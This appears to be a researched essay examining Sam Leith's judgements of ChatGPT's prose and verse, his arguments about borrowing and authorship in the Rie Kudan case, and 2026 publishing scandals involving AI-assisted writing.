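# Sam Leith on ChatGPT's prose, style and the craft of writing

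## Leith's standards for prose and his first tests of ChatGPT

Sam Leith is a British journalist and author, and the literary editor of The Spectator, a London weekly of politics and culture. He previously held the same post at the Daily Telegraph. In the autumn of 2026 he was still at The Spectator, hosting its books podcast and writing columns on subjects ranging from plagiarism to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. In December 2022, about two weeks after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, he gave it a series of writing tasks and published his verdicts. He has since continued to judge machine-written prose and verse in The Spectator, the online magazine UnHerd and his own newsletter. *Rhetoric always finds a way* (2026), an account by University of Amsterdam students of a visit he made in March 2026, reports that he got a laugh for saying he was "kind of against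 AI".

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After the words "the cat sat on the", it rates "mat" as likely and "parliament" as unlikely. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has written what can be a whole essay or sonnet.

Leith's best-known book on language is *You Talkin' to Me?* (2011), published in America as *Words Like Loaded Pistols*. It is an introduction to rhetoric, which he defines as "the attempt by one human being to influence another in words". One of his examples is a sentence whose purpose changes with its audience, "Tony has a venereal disease and halitosis". A receptionist who reads it to a doctor from a set of test results is passing on information. A barrister could use it to discredit Tony's account of his past, and a friend could murmur it in a nightclub to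 stop someone going home with him. *Guided by Voices*, a review in The Wilson Quarterly, highlights another example from the book, Colonel Tim Collins's speech to British troops on the eve of the Iraq war. The speech thrilled reporters and President Bush, but a senior officer later told Leith that it had probably failed to move the young soldiers Collins was addressing.

The book also covers figures of speech, the patterns that orators use to make their words memorable. Antithesis sets two contrasting ideas in parallel phrases. LitCharts' study guide *Antithesis* gives Neil Armstrong's "one small step for a man, one giant leap for mankind" as an example. A tricolon is a run of three parallel words, phrases or clauses, as in Julius Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered".

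In *Tricola*, a 2026 newsletter, Leith argued that a tricolon works mainly through its sound. His favourite example comes from the Labour politician Douglas Alexander, who called himself "Scottish by birth, by choice and by aspiration". People don't choose where they are born or aspire to be what they already are, so the three claims contradict one another. Leith thinks hardly anyone noticed because the rhythm is so soothing.

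He carried the same concern with sound into *Write to the Point* (2017), his guide to clear prose. Patrick West (2018), reviewing it, found the grammar section a little forbidding and the pages on cadence and euphony the best in the book. He also quoted approvingly Leith's principle that knowing your audience matters more than knowing rules. Perry Newsome, a student who summarised a talk Leith gave at the London School of Economics in 2018, recorded his advice to keep words and sentences short, put the subject and verb early, and read the draft aloud to find awkward passages. Leith went further in his Prospect magazine essay *What makes good writing good?* (2018), claiming that good writing "almost always seems so because it sounds right". He pointed out that the last line of *Middlemarch* scans like a limerick.

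He has also written a book of comic, topical poems, *Our Times in Rhymes* (2019), so he had some practice writing metrical verse before he complained that ChatGPT couldn't make lines scan.

### The column of 12 December 2022

Leith reported his tests in The Spectator under the headline *ChatGPT: a world-class BS machine* (2022). He described himself as "hyped" and as one of the many people bombarding the new chatbot with trivial requests. Most of his were literary.

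Leith first tested ChatGPT on form by asking for a Petrarchan sonnet about hamburgers. The two main kinds of English sonnet have fourteen lines, normally in iambic pentameter (ten syllables that alternate light and heavy), but their rhyme schemes differ. In the table, lines with the same letter rhyme.

| Kind of sonnet | Rhyme scheme | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Petrarchan | ABBAABBA, then usually CDECDE or CDCDCD | Eight lines, a turn in the thought, then six lines |
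| Shakespearean | ABAB CDCD EFEF GG | Three groups of four lines, then a couplet |

A reader can usually tell a Petrarchan sonnet from a Shakespearean one by the third line, which rhymes with the second line in the Petrarchan form and with the first in the Shakespearean. The Petrarchan scheme is harder in English because the poet has to find four words for each of the first two rhymes. Leith's request therefore tested whether ChatGPT could pick the right scheme, fill it with real rhymes and keep to the metre. Leith says he got "a sort-of Shakespearean sonnet with the rhymes all wrong and unscanned lines", and he concluded that ChatGPT had no idea what a Petrarchan sonnet was.

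Leith next tested pastiche, the imitation of a particular author's style, by asking for poems in the style of W. H. Auden, Walt Whitman and e. e. cummings. He wrote that ChatGPT "gave me poems by Auden and Whitman and cummings", which seems to mean that it reproduced existing poems or near copies of them. He names no titles, so nobody can now check how close the copies were.

ChatGPT had kept the original words when imitating Auden and the others, but when Leith asked for a poem about cheese in the style of Emily Dickinson, it failed to reproduce her manner. Dickinson wrote in short hymn-like stanzas, with dashes, odd capitals and inexact rhymes, and Leith reckoned she was "surely not the hardest person to spoof". ChatGPT produced doggerel about cheese, with none of her diction. Together these requests are a fair test of pastiche, since an imitator has to keep a writer's manner without reusing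 the original words.

To test its prose, Leith asked ChatGPT for erotica in the style of Alan Bennett, the English playwright whose characters tend towards embarrassment and understatement. This is the only task for which he printed any of the output. The passage has a woman in "a tight-fitting dress that hugged her curves in all the right places", then describes desire coursing through the narrator's veins. The sentence about the dress is grammatical and on the subject, but any reader who knows Bennett's monologues can see that it is stock romantic fiction.

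ChatGPT did much better when Leith asked it to describe style. It contrasted the critics William Empson and Cyril Connolly, and the horror novelist Stephen King with his British counterpart James Herbert. Leith judged both comparisons "spot on", if broad-brush. This may be the column's most interesting result, though he passes over it quickly. A model that can correctly describe how two writers differ has something in it that corresponds to their styles, but in these tests that did not enable ChatGPT to write like them.

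The last literary task was an essay on race in the work of Ursula Le Guin, the American fantasy and science-fiction novelist. ChatGPT produced a plausible, rather vague argument with evidence from two or three of her books. Much of the argument depended on the claim that Ged, the hero of *A Wizard of Earthsea*, is white and learns to rely on his moral qualities instead of his racial privilege, but Ged has red-brown skin. When Leith pointed this out, ChatGPT in effect said "oops". When he asked for the same essay a day later, ChatGPT left the book out.

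The phrase "bullshit machine" comes from this episode. Leith's point was that a teacher who hadn't read the novel might have accepted the essay, because nothing in its wording revealed the mistake. Leith doesn't cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but his meaning is close to Frankfurt's, who used "bullshit" for talk produced without regard to whether it is true. The complaint also reflects Leith's work on rhetoric, since he had written a book showing how fluent language can keep an audience from noticing a gap in an argument, and ChatGPT produced fluent language on demand.

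Leith admired ChatGPT's speed and "wholly grammatical" English, and thought it handled what looked like abstract concepts impressively. It had given him a decent explanation of quantum superposition. He expected it to pass for human in conversation now and then, and thought it could be useful for drafting technical documents. But he found that it lacked "tone, diction, cadence, irony" and any real understanding of the concepts it was stringing together. Borrowing a word from David Foster Wallace's writing on tennis, he said it had no "touch". He described its default prose as "pure Wikipedia", with clumsy repetitions.

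That list follows from his books. Tone and diction depend on a sense of who is reading. Irony needs a reader who shares enough with the writer to catch what is left unsaid, and Leith had been telling students to listen for cadence since at least 2018. He did not mention antithesis or the tricolon. Chatbots now use antithesis heavily, in the form "it's not X, it's Y", and Dead Language Society's *Why ChatGPT writes like that* ranks it as probably their favourite device. Leith later came to treat such signs of chatbot writing as old rhetorical figures.

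In his other verdict, Leith called ChatGPT "a marvellously clever toy" and denied that it was a leap towards artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can match people at all kinds of tasks. He compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, the novelty that answers questions with stock phrases. The subheading on the London page of his column is blunter: "just a clever toy". He likened the excitement to that over Richard Branson's spaceflights and Elon Musk's Mars landings, which were always a year or two away. But a bad sonnet is weak evidence about general intelligence, and most of this part of the column relies on other people's past hype.

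### How much weight the tests can bear

Leith's tests were for a newspaper-style column and shouldn't be held to laboratory standards, but later writers need to know how he got his results before they can use them. He was the only judge, and he knew that a machine had written everything he was judging. He describes his requests without giving their exact wording, and the only answer he prints any of is the line of mock Bennett. The Le Guin essay is the only task he says he repeated. He doesn't seem to have rerun the tests on a newer model in any 2023 column.

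It matters that these were single attempts, because a chatbot chooses among likely words partly at random and can answer the same request well one time and poorly the next. Seth Perlow, another early tester, had better luck. In *AI didn't ruin chess; it won't ruin poetry*, written in February 2023, he described asking ChatGPT for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a request that Alan Turing had imagined putting to a machine in 1950. In under a minute he had a complete rhyming poem that began "Upon the Firth of Forth, a bridge doth stand". The line is stale, but it scans perfectly. Perlow hadn't asked for the Petrarchan form, so his result doesn't contradict Leith's, but it suggests that "unscanned lines" describes one poem more than the program.

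Some of the tests also depend more than others on Leith's taste. Anyone can check a rhyme scheme or look up the colour of Ged's skin, but readers have to trust Leith's judgement, which is good, on whether a poem has "the faintest hint" of Dickinson. He was less reliable on the technology. He thought it odd that ChatGPT drew on information from the web yet "primly" denied being able to search it. The denial was accurate, because the first version had no connection to the web and relied only on the text from its training.

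The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who had written poetry with OpenAI's earlier models, says those models could be dark and inventive, while later ones could do little except rhyme, in a tone of "Hallmark blandness". Gwern calls this change "mode collapse", meaning that a model that could write in many ways keeps falling back on a few, and dates the recovery of machine poetry to late 2024 and 2025. If Gwern is right, some of what Leith heard as a machine's lack of feeling for style came from how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

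### Newer models on the same tasks

Models now handle set forms much better, though assessments of the improvement vary. The psychologist Keith Holyoak (2026) credits recent models with "striking abilities" that extend to formal verse. Conrad Steel (2025), who teaches English at Oxford, finds machine verse in itself unremarkable. He argues that rhyme and metre are fairly simple algorithms, and that programmers were already generating poems in the 1950s.

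*POEMetric* (Li, Wang and Wilkinson, 2026), the largest test of form, took 203 human poems in seven fixed forms, 71 of them sonnets, and asked 30 models to write on the same themes in the same forms. The newest models dated from early 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on form, with 4.26 out of 5, but it was also the judge. Human experts who read a small sample gave it 4.10. A stricter check, by a program that tested metre and rhyme, put its accuracy at only 0.50. These models had an easier task than ChatGPT had with the hamburgers, because the request specified the metre and rhyme scheme. Even so, some of the weaker ones fell back on the most common pattern, writing ballads that rhymed ABAB when the instructions said ABCB. The Petrarchan sonnet Leith requested had drifted towards the Shakespearean form in much the same way.

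The human experts rated the human poems higher on overall quality, at 3.46 against 2.40 for the best model. Gemini scored six creative abilities, including imagery and emotional resonance. The widest gap was in idiosyncrasy, the sense of a particular person behind the poem, which is fairly close to what Leith meant by "touch". Human poets scored 3.95 on it, and the highest-scoring of the leading models scored 2.17.

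*Creating a digital poet* (2026) took a model through a poetry workshop, with expert criticism and repeated revision. The model wrote coherent free verse but still couldn't reliably keep to strict metre and rhyme. Gwern, in *Human Perception at a Red Light*, had more success in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger model. Asked to rewrite a human poem under formal constraints, it chose a sonnet for one of its versions. Gwern thought the rewrites were better than the original, though the gains were "mostly local". A model of this class very likely has some idea what a Petrarchan sonnet is, so Leith's finding on that point is probably out of date.

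His complaint about repetition has held up better. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models whose weights are free to download, which excludes the strongest commercial systems. They didn't measure form or metre. Every model could rhyme thousands of different words but relied heavily on a few of them. The most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of all the rhymes, compared with about 12 per cent in a much smaller collection of published human poems. The word "light" appeared in more than 40 per cent of each model's poems. The Ministral family of models opened a sixth of its poems with "in twilight's hush".

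*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) comes close to repeating Leith's Whitman test. Three models from 2024 each wrote 300 poems in the style of Whitman and 300 in the style of Wordsworth, from a one-line request much like Leith's. Software could easily separate the imitations from the real poems. The best clue was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and the imitations were more regular than the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imitations of Whitman had about half the variety of vocabulary of his real poems, over a similar number of words. Software can pick up differences that no reader would hear, though, and experiments with readers have given more mixed results.

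Some readers do hear a likeness. The editor of PN Review, a British poetry magazine, asked ChatGPT for a poem in his own style and in the magazine's *Editorial* (2026) called the result "not quite parody, not quite poem". It had his repetitions and strained diction, and he thought a casual acquaintance might have taken it for his. Dickinson's slant rhymes, near-misses such as "soul" and "all", have proved harder to imitate. In The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?*, a critic describes trying to get them from GPT-4.5, a model of early 2025. It defined them correctly but couldn't write them. Leith had found the same gap between describing and doing with Empson and Connolly.

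*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), the most recent comparison, tested six newer models on prose. Researchers showed them three reviews by the same author, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a fourth on a new topic. Most of the results, including those from GPT 5.2 Pro, differed widely from the author's own writing on a statistical measure of style, though Claude Opus came close for some authors. The easiest writers to copy were those whose own reviews were most alike, and a distinctive style made no reliable difference. If the same holds for poets, Leith was wrong to assume that Dickinson would be easy to copy.

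## His argument from literary history about borrowing, chance and authorship

In January 2024 Leith turned from what ChatGPT could write by itself to what a novelist could do with it. The Japanese writer Rie Kudan had just won the Akutagawa Prize, one of her country's most prestigious literary awards, for a novel about an architect designing a comfortable prison in Tokyo. She then told reporters that about 5 per cent of the book quoted ChatGPT's sentences verbatim. The following week Leith defended her in UnHerd, in an essay headed *ChatGPT will kill off the Romantic genius* (2024). He considered whether Kudan had cheated and whether the judges had made fools of themselves, like a wine expert who picks Blue Nun in a blind tasting. He answered no to both, and his argument goes roughly like this:

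1. Kudan chose which of ChatGPT's sentences to use, so she didn't cheat.
2. If the judges found the novel flawless, its origins don't make it any worse.
3. The inspired author who creates from nothing is a Romantic idea, "a two-century blip".
4. Writers have long let chance, or a fixed rule, determine part of a text.
5. Every writer learns from earlier reading, much as a language model learns from its training text.

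### What Kudan took from ChatGPT

The English edition, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, spells her name Qudan. Its heroine consults a chatbot called AI-built. According to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*, Kudan explained after the announcement drew attention that ChatGPT's text appears only in this chatbot's replies and that she had modified it. So "verbatim" was too strong. She also told Itakura (2025), in *Qudan Rie*, that she had come up with the 5 per cent figure on the spot at the press conference.

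The novel grew out of her conversations with ChatGPT. She was unsure of her future as a writer and asked it how to recover when she felt down. The answer reminded her of a psychiatrist's advice column, but as she went on she noticed how the exchange differed from talking to a person, and she wanted to put that discomfort into fiction. *This Novel Turned ChatGPT Panic Into Art* (Thorbecke, 2025) quotes the heroine, who shares this discomfort, complaining that the chatbot is "used to stealing the words of others without repercussion".

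Leith said Kudan was using AI language to make a point about AI language, but he doesn't mention that the sentences are a chatbot's lines in the novel. That fact makes her easier to defend. Giving a fictional chatbot a real chatbot's words is much like using a court transcript in a play, and if the lines sound hollow, that suits the character. A critic in the Sydney Review of Books found the 5 per cent "less alarming" for this reason. One of the prize judges, Keiichiro Hirano, said the committee didn't see her use of AI as a problem, according to apicciano, a blog at the City University of New York. But the novel is a poor test of Leith's wider claims, because very few writers use ChatGPT for the purpose of sounding like it.

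Kudan's later story "Shadow Rain" is a harder case. An editor at the advertising magazine Kōkoku proposed that she write 5 per cent of it and AI the other 95. She accepted, partly because interviewers kept asking about the AI-written 5 per cent of her earlier work and she hoped people would compare the two. The story is online with the prompts that produced it. She said the AI "didn't come up with any ideas far beyond human intelligence".

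### Quality and credit

Leith defends the judges by relying on Roland Barthes, the French critic who published "The Death of the Author" in 1967. Barthes held that readers make a text's meaning and that the author's intentions have no special authority over it. He called writing "the destruction of every voice, of every point of origin", a line that PN Review quotes in discussing language models. But Barthes was writing about what a text means, and Leith needs a claim about how good it is. One of his UnHerd readers raised this difficulty by asking what makes a critic "decent" if all interpretations are equally valid. The judges' verdict is also weaker than it sounds, because "flawless" was the word of one judge, Shuichi Yoshida, as The Daily Beast's *Novelist Scoops Literary Prize—Then Reveals She Used ChatGPT* reports.

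Leith could drop Barthes and keep the simpler point that someone who admired a page before learning where it came from has no obvious reason to admire it less afterwards. *LLMs and Literature*, a forum post by a professionally published writer, defends a similar view with the example of a sunset, which can be beautiful although nobody intended anything by it.

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang disagrees. In an interview with Andrew Erickson, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), he imagined a machine that makes a deeply moving picture each time someone presses a button. He argued that nobody could respond to every picture with rapture, because the endless supply would make them all seem disposable. He concluded that the value of art depends partly on what we know about how it was made. His example is persuasive about pictures made by the thousand, but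 it is a weak objection to Kudan, who wrote one novel and decided when it was finished.

Some readers accused her of cheating, according to GLLI's *#WITMonth* (2026). Others knew she had used ChatGPT and liked the book anyway. Her publisher's press release, carried in Washinmura's *Akutagawa Prize-Winning Novel 'Tokyo Sympathy Tower' (Rie Qudan) to be Released* (2026), says the Financial Times and The Paris Review both put it among their books of 2025. Publishers choose which praise to repeat, but Leith had predicted that readers would agree with the judges, and some clearly do.

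Leith defends Kudan by pointing to her choices, then defends the judges by saying that the author hardly matters. These arguments are in tension, but they can both be true if cheating is a question of who deserves the credit, while quality depends on the words. A prize combines the two questions, though, because the judges read a book and then honour a person.

### The "two-century blip"

Leith argues that writers before the Romantics often gained status by borrowing. Chaucer kept referring to "myn auctor", the older authority he was supposedly following. In *Troilus and Criseyde* he credits one Lollius, whom scholars have never found, and doesn't name Boccaccio, whose poem he was adapting. Milton reworked the Bible, and Shakespeare took plots from Holinshed's *Chronicles*. Leith dates the belief that a real writer creates alone, out of some inner essence, to the Romantics, around 1800.

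Leith is right about the borrowing, but the objection to literary theft is much older than that. In the first century, the Roman poet Martial complained about a rival who recited Martial's poems as his own. In the 1760s the novelist Laurence Sterne copied passages from Robert Burton's *The Anatomy of Melancholy* without acknowledgement, including Burton's attack on writers who copy. John Ferriar, a Manchester physician, was the first to notice. He wrote in 1793, in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Love and Theft*, "I do not mean to treat him as a Plagiarist". Ferriar took the forgiving view that Leith favours, but he wouldn't have needed to say so unless his readers thought plagiarism shameful.

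The older complaint was about taking credit for someone else's work. Kudan volunteered that she had used AI, though only after she had won, unlike the writer Alex Preston, who later used AI without disclosing it.

The idea of single authorship can be recent and still worth keeping. Orion's Belt's *Escaping the AI Wasteland* (2025) points out that ghostwriters wrote the Nancy Drew books and that James Patterson manages many ghostwriters, yet each cover carries a single name. Single authorship may be a fiction in such cases, "but the fiction matters", because people still think of art as the expression of an individual spirit.

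### Chance, rules and finished sentences

Leith's first example of a writer giving up control is Tristan Tzara, a leader of Dada, an art movement that ridiculed art. Tzara's recipe for a poem comes from *Dada manifeste sur l'amour faible et l'amour amer* (1921), which he had read aloud at a Paris gallery in December 1920. In the English version, *How to Make a Dadaist Poem*, he tells the reader to pick a newspaper article as long as the intended poem, cut it into single words, shake them gently in a bag and copy them down in the order they come out. He promises the reader that "the poem will be like you" and that the result will be an "infinitely original" writer. Leith leaves out this joke, which is a pity, because Tzara is mocking the same idea of genius that Leith wants to get rid of.

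In the 1960s William S. Burroughs and Brion Gysin cut up pages of prose, or folded two pages together and read straight across the join. Georges Perec belonged to Oulipo, a French group that wrote under strict rules it invented, and he wrote a novel without the letter E. Italo Calvino built a novel around a tarot pack, and B. S. Johnson published one as loose pages in a box. Leith suggests that even the sonnet is a kind of algorithm, or set procedure. These examples seem to differ, though, in who wrote the sentences.

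| Writer | What the writer gave up | Who wrote the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Tzara | The order of the words | Nobody; the words came from a newspaper |
| Burroughs and Gysin | Which phrases would meet | Other authors, until the scissors or the fold broke them up |
| Perec | Every word containing an E | Perec |
| Calvino | Some of the plot, to the cards | Calvino |
| Johnson | The order of reading | Johnson |
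| Kudan | Much of her chatbot's wording | ChatGPT, with Kudan's changes |

Perec had to find every word himself, and his rule made that harder. Tzara and Burroughs took their words from elsewhere but destroyed the original sense. Kudan's use of ChatGPT is the only case in the table where the writer was given sentences that already made sense and answered her questions.

The accidents also differ, because Tzara's bag produces combinations of words that nobody would expect, while a language model tends to lead a writer back towards familiar phrasing. A commenter on *LLMs and Literature* blames this on mode collapse, as Gwern does, and argues that chatbots' fiction soon has no originality beyond what the user put into the prompt. The commenter then tried Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, and read its 9,500-word story to the end, though it still had some of the usual clichés.

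Chiang makes a similar distinction. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination. Chiang doesn't object, because the coins prompted Dick to write but he still had to do the writing. He calls art "a concentrated form of intention". A short prompt contains few decisions, so he thinks the intention in the long text it produces is too diluted for the text to count as art.

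Leith has a good reply, at least for Kudan. Choosing what to keep is also a decision, and a writer who cuts and alters a chatbot's lines can make one about every sentence. Chiang's standard would also seem to exclude Tzara, who decides almost nothing after picking the article, though Chiang might accept that. But in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang allows that using language models to write about language models might open up "certain creative possibilities", even if he expects it to remain a niche. That describes Kudan's novel rather well, so he and Leith may not disagree much about it.

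The reply gets weaker as the machine writes more of the text. If it wrote 95 per cent, a writer would have to sift and revise a great deal to make as many decisions per page as someone writing from scratch, and the machine would have saved very little work.

### Reading and training

The last step in Leith's argument depends on intertextuality, the theory that every text gets its meaning from other texts. A headline such as "To buy or not to buy" is a joke only to people who know *Hamlet*. According to the theory, ordinary words work the same way, because readers associate them with all the places they have seen them before. Leith concludes that every author is "a meat-brained ChatGPT", trained on a lifetime's reading.

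Leith's comparison shows that writers and models both depend on earlier writing, but not that they are the same kind of thing. A novelist reads for many reasons besides predicting the next word, and also has experiences outside reading, such as childhood. Rainer Bornfree, in *Artificial Fiction*, traces writing to both "reading and living", but Leith's comparison covers only the reading.

Chiang also has a thought experiment about this. Someone types an idea for a plot into a kiosk, and a hidden librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the customer isn't the book's author. Someone who reads the library's books and then writes one is an author, even if the new book is derivative. Both books draw on other books, so intertextuality can't explain the difference, which for Chiang lies in who did the writing.

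Leith ends with questions rather than asserting that there is no difference between people and machines. He asks whether the writer might be a mirror, reflecting other people's light, rather than a lamp. He credits the image to Martin Amis, though M. H. Abrams had used it in 1953 as the title of a book on Romantic theory, which supports Leith's point about borrowing. He also wonders whether we guard the line between people and machines so fiercely because we fear it is only "a temporary distinction of degree". People may well be touchy about this and still be right. Even so, his questions mark a real shift from December 2022, when he was sure that ChatGPT didn't understand the concepts it was stringing together. Better models could close a gap in quality, but that wouldn't address Chiang's objection, which is about who makes the decisions.

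### Copyright and Dylan Thomas's thefts

Leith regarded copyright as a business matter, separate from the merit of Kudan's novel. He wrote in UnHerd that training a model on authors' work without permission or payment was "a violation deserving of redress", and suggested, perhaps half-seriously, that 5 per cent of Kudan's prize money should go to the Japanese authors concerned. In *AI needs to be regulated* (The Spectator, February 2025), he condemned the British government's plan to let technology companies train on copyright work without permission or compensation as a "reverse Robin Hood notion".

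One UnHerd reader pressed him on the comparison with human reading, asking why only the AI companies should pay if authors also train on copyright books without permission. The Spectator's *Should AI be allowed to train itself off this column?* (2024), almost certainly by Leith, offers an answer. The columnist concedes that training isn't quite republishing and may be more like borrowing a library book, but objects that the companies copy millions of works for profit and then compete with the people who made them. Someone can make this objection and still think that readers and models learn in similar ways.

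Chiang points out that plagiarism is separate from copyright infringement. Once the copyright in Ansel Adams's photographs expires, anyone may sell them, but nobody else may claim to have taken them. Leith wrote about plagiarism in January 2026, in The Spectator's *Who cares if Dylan Thomas was a plagiarist?* (2026). The scholar Alessandro Gallenzi had discovered that Thomas, between the ages of 11 and 14, published at least a dozen poems by other people under his own name. Thomas took mostly light verse from Punch and The Boys' Own Paper, sometimes changing the title or a few words. According to Plagiarism Today's *The Strange Plagiarism Case of Dylan Thomas* (2026), Gallenzi thinks Thomas wanted to impress his schoolmates and his father, who taught English at the school.

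Leith is forgiving of the young Thomas's stealing. He starts from T. S. Eliot's remark that immature poets imitate and mature poets steal, and jokes that if Eliot had been ChatGPT he would have faced a class action. He stresses that great poets know exactly what to steal, which takes an "ear", an intuitive sense of which words will surprise, where a line should break and how the vowels run through it. He thinks Thomas already had one, because he stole good verse when there was probably plenty of dross in the same magazines. The evidence for this is thin, since Leith admits that the dross is a "hunch", and the editors of Punch had already done much of the choosing.

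Leith had defended Kudan on similar grounds, saying that she did the selecting. The rest of the column fits the UnHerd essay less well. Leith's highest praise for the adult Thomas is that he was "considerably original", a "one-off" in whose poems Leith can't see much of anybody else. That is close to the Romantic idea of the author that Leith had dismissed two years earlier. Eliot's next words, which Leith doesn't quote, might have helped him. Eliot wrote that bad poets spoil what they take and good ones turn it into something better, or at least different. By that standard, the schoolboy Thomas's poems were plain theft, but Kudan made something different out of ChatGPT's sentences by giving them to a chatbot that her heroine distrusts.

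## Cases from publishing in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025 Leith had turned from a novelist who gave ChatGPT a few pages to the many people using it for jokes. They were redrawing film scenes, paintings and selfies in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. The White House had joined in with a cartoon of immigration agents arresting a weeping felon. *AI slop is flooding the zone* (Leith, 2025) responded to the trend with two accounts of the harm AI might do.

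Leith described two accounts of the harm AI could do. In the one he called "minatory", meaning threatening, AI might poison the information that democracies rely on, put huge numbers of people out of work, help terrorists make new diseases at home or even wipe us out. He saw no sign that any of this was about to happen, but thought people should take it seriously because experts do. He thought the other account, a trivial one, was already coming true, as AI filled the world with slop, meaning machine-made text, images or video produced in bulk with little care for quality.

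Leith objected to the pictures as art, setting aside the copying of Miyazaki's films and the water that data centres use, though he thought both mattered. He argued that the look of a Ghibli film stands for a whole way of telling stories, and that ChatGPT had copied only the look. He compared this to putting McDonald's golden arches on a building where nobody could make a hamburger.

He also defended gatekeepers. Before a book reaches the front table of a bookshop, it has to convince an agent, an editor, a publisher's acquisitions meeting and the shop's buyers. Self-publishing removed those barriers, sometimes with good results, as with Solvej Balle's admired novel *On the Calculation of Volume*, which was originally self-published. But Balle still had to write it, and Leith thinks the hours of work expose a bad idea. Generative AI removes the need for that work too. He thought "write me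 a new sally rooney novel" might be a plausible request within a couple of years.

This argument suits books better than memes, since few people who turned a selfie into a cartoon can have thought they were making art. It also depends heavily on the judgment of gatekeepers. In two of the three publishing scandals Leith wrote about in 2026, professional editors or judges had approved the disputed text.

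### Matt Goodwin and "bookiness"

The exception was *Suicide of a Nation*, which Matt Goodwin published himself. Goodwin is a former academic who studied populism and then stood unsuccessfully for parliament for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The writer Andy Twelves found factual errors in the book, and ChatGPT web addresses in some of its footnotes. In *The illusion and delusion of Matt Goodwin* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), Leith added that quotations from Cicero, Livy, Friedrich Hayek, Roger Scruton and others appeared to be misattributed or invented, and that Goodwin still hadn't produced satisfactory sources for them. Goodwin answered that he had used AI only "to obtain datasets", which he said was standard practice. That might explain the web addresses but not the quotations.

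Leith didn't claim to know how much Goodwin had relied on AI. He pointed out that Twelves had also found basic spelling and grammar mistakes, which suggest that Goodwin wrote the text himself. This is a good point because faultless grammar was one of the few things Leith had praised in ChatGPT's prose in 2022. Merrick (2026), in *Matt Goodwin's intellectual suicide*, noticed that the false quotations all have the same "flattened style" as Goodwin's own writing. This similarity doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote them.

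Leith was more interested in why Goodwin had written a book at all, when most of his income came from social media, his newsletter, journalism and television. His answer was "bookiness", his word for the prestige that books and book-learning keep even as fewer people read books. He cited a Daily Telegraph survey in which today's elites were the least likely of any group to read books. Goodwin still wanted footnotes and famous names, and Leith called the made-up quotations "clumsy tributes" to real scholarship.

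According to Leith, chatbots also sell bookiness. They give a student or a self-published author "the illusion that you've read the books" that the chatbot quotes. In his newsletter piece *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*, he compared language models to a parasite that threatens to kill its host. He argued that they were trained on books and, as cheating machines, depend on people's esteem for books, but that the more people let chatbots read and write for them, the less reason anyone has to respect books.

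The comparison works for cheating but not for chatbots in general. A historian of books who commented on the newsletter said chatbots have "a million uses beyond reading and writing", and people who want help with a spreadsheet don't care whether books are prestigious. A model already trained on a library also won't lose that training when readers lose interest in books. Leith's worry about authors is more convincing. Even if the Goodwins of the future write their own books, he asked, "who's going to believe they did so?"

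### Alex Preston's review

On the afternoon the Goodwin column appeared, Leith learned that the New York Times had cut ties with the critic Alex Preston. Parts of a review by Preston matched Christobel Kent's Guardian review of the same book, and he had admitted using AI. Leith was baffled, because Preston had made his name before ChatGPT existed, he had written for Leith at The Spectator, and the New York Times is about the most prestigious place to publish a review.

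Leith asked Preston what he had been thinking and printed the answer with his permission. Preston said his draft was too short and he was rushing, so he asked an AI tool to expand and smooth it and to apply American spelling and the paper's house style. He looked at how it had tidied the ending but didn't notice that it had also added language from Kent's review. He insisted that the review was still mostly his own, called the episode a "serious lapse" and said he was ashamed.

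Leith wondered whether Preston's AI explanation was a cover for ordinary plagiarism, but decided that nobody sane would copy the Guardian in the New York Times and expect to get away with it. He believes Preston, but doesn't think the explanation excuses him.

Leith also found some cause for optimism. Most critics file their reviews a few weeks before a book comes out, when a chatbot has few or no other reviews to draw on. He suspects that Kent's lines came through "nearly undigested" because the tool had fewer sources than usual to blend. One of his readers argued more bluntly that a chatbot can only look at what other critics have said if it hasn't read the book, so asking it to extend a review is asking for plagiarism.

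Leith is probably right about what happened to Preston, though he doesn't distinguish training from web search. A language model blends sources during training, but Kent's review was very recent, so the tool presumably found it by searching the web. Leith's optimism also assumes that the chatbot has no access to the book. A critic with a digital proof could upload it, and the chatbot could then write about the book without copying anyone's review.

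In a footnote, Leith asks whether friendship and politics have made him too kind to Preston and too quick to think badly of Goodwin. He admits the cases are comparable, because both men used AI to some extent and damaged their reputations by doing so. But Preston is mortified, while Goodwin is "blusteringly defiant".

Leith's judgement of Goodwin doesn't seem to depend on politics. *Suicide of an author's credibility*, in the conservative magazine The Critic, argued that Goodwin had not helped his own causes. The Nerve found nobody on the right who had publicly supported him except the president of Students for Reform UK. Leith's view of Preston is harder to check, because it rests mainly on Preston's word and on Leith's opinion of him as a critic.

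### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is for unpublished fiction, drew 7,806 entries in 2026. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, from Trinidad. In the story, a poor farmer becomes obsessed with a woman who works in the village rum shop, and he plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well.

On 18 May, days after the announcement, the writer Nabeel Qureshi said on X that ChatGPT had written the story. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who specialises in AI, agreed. He cited Pangram, an AI detector (software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text), which rated the story 100 per cent AI-generated. He added, "come on, if you know you know".

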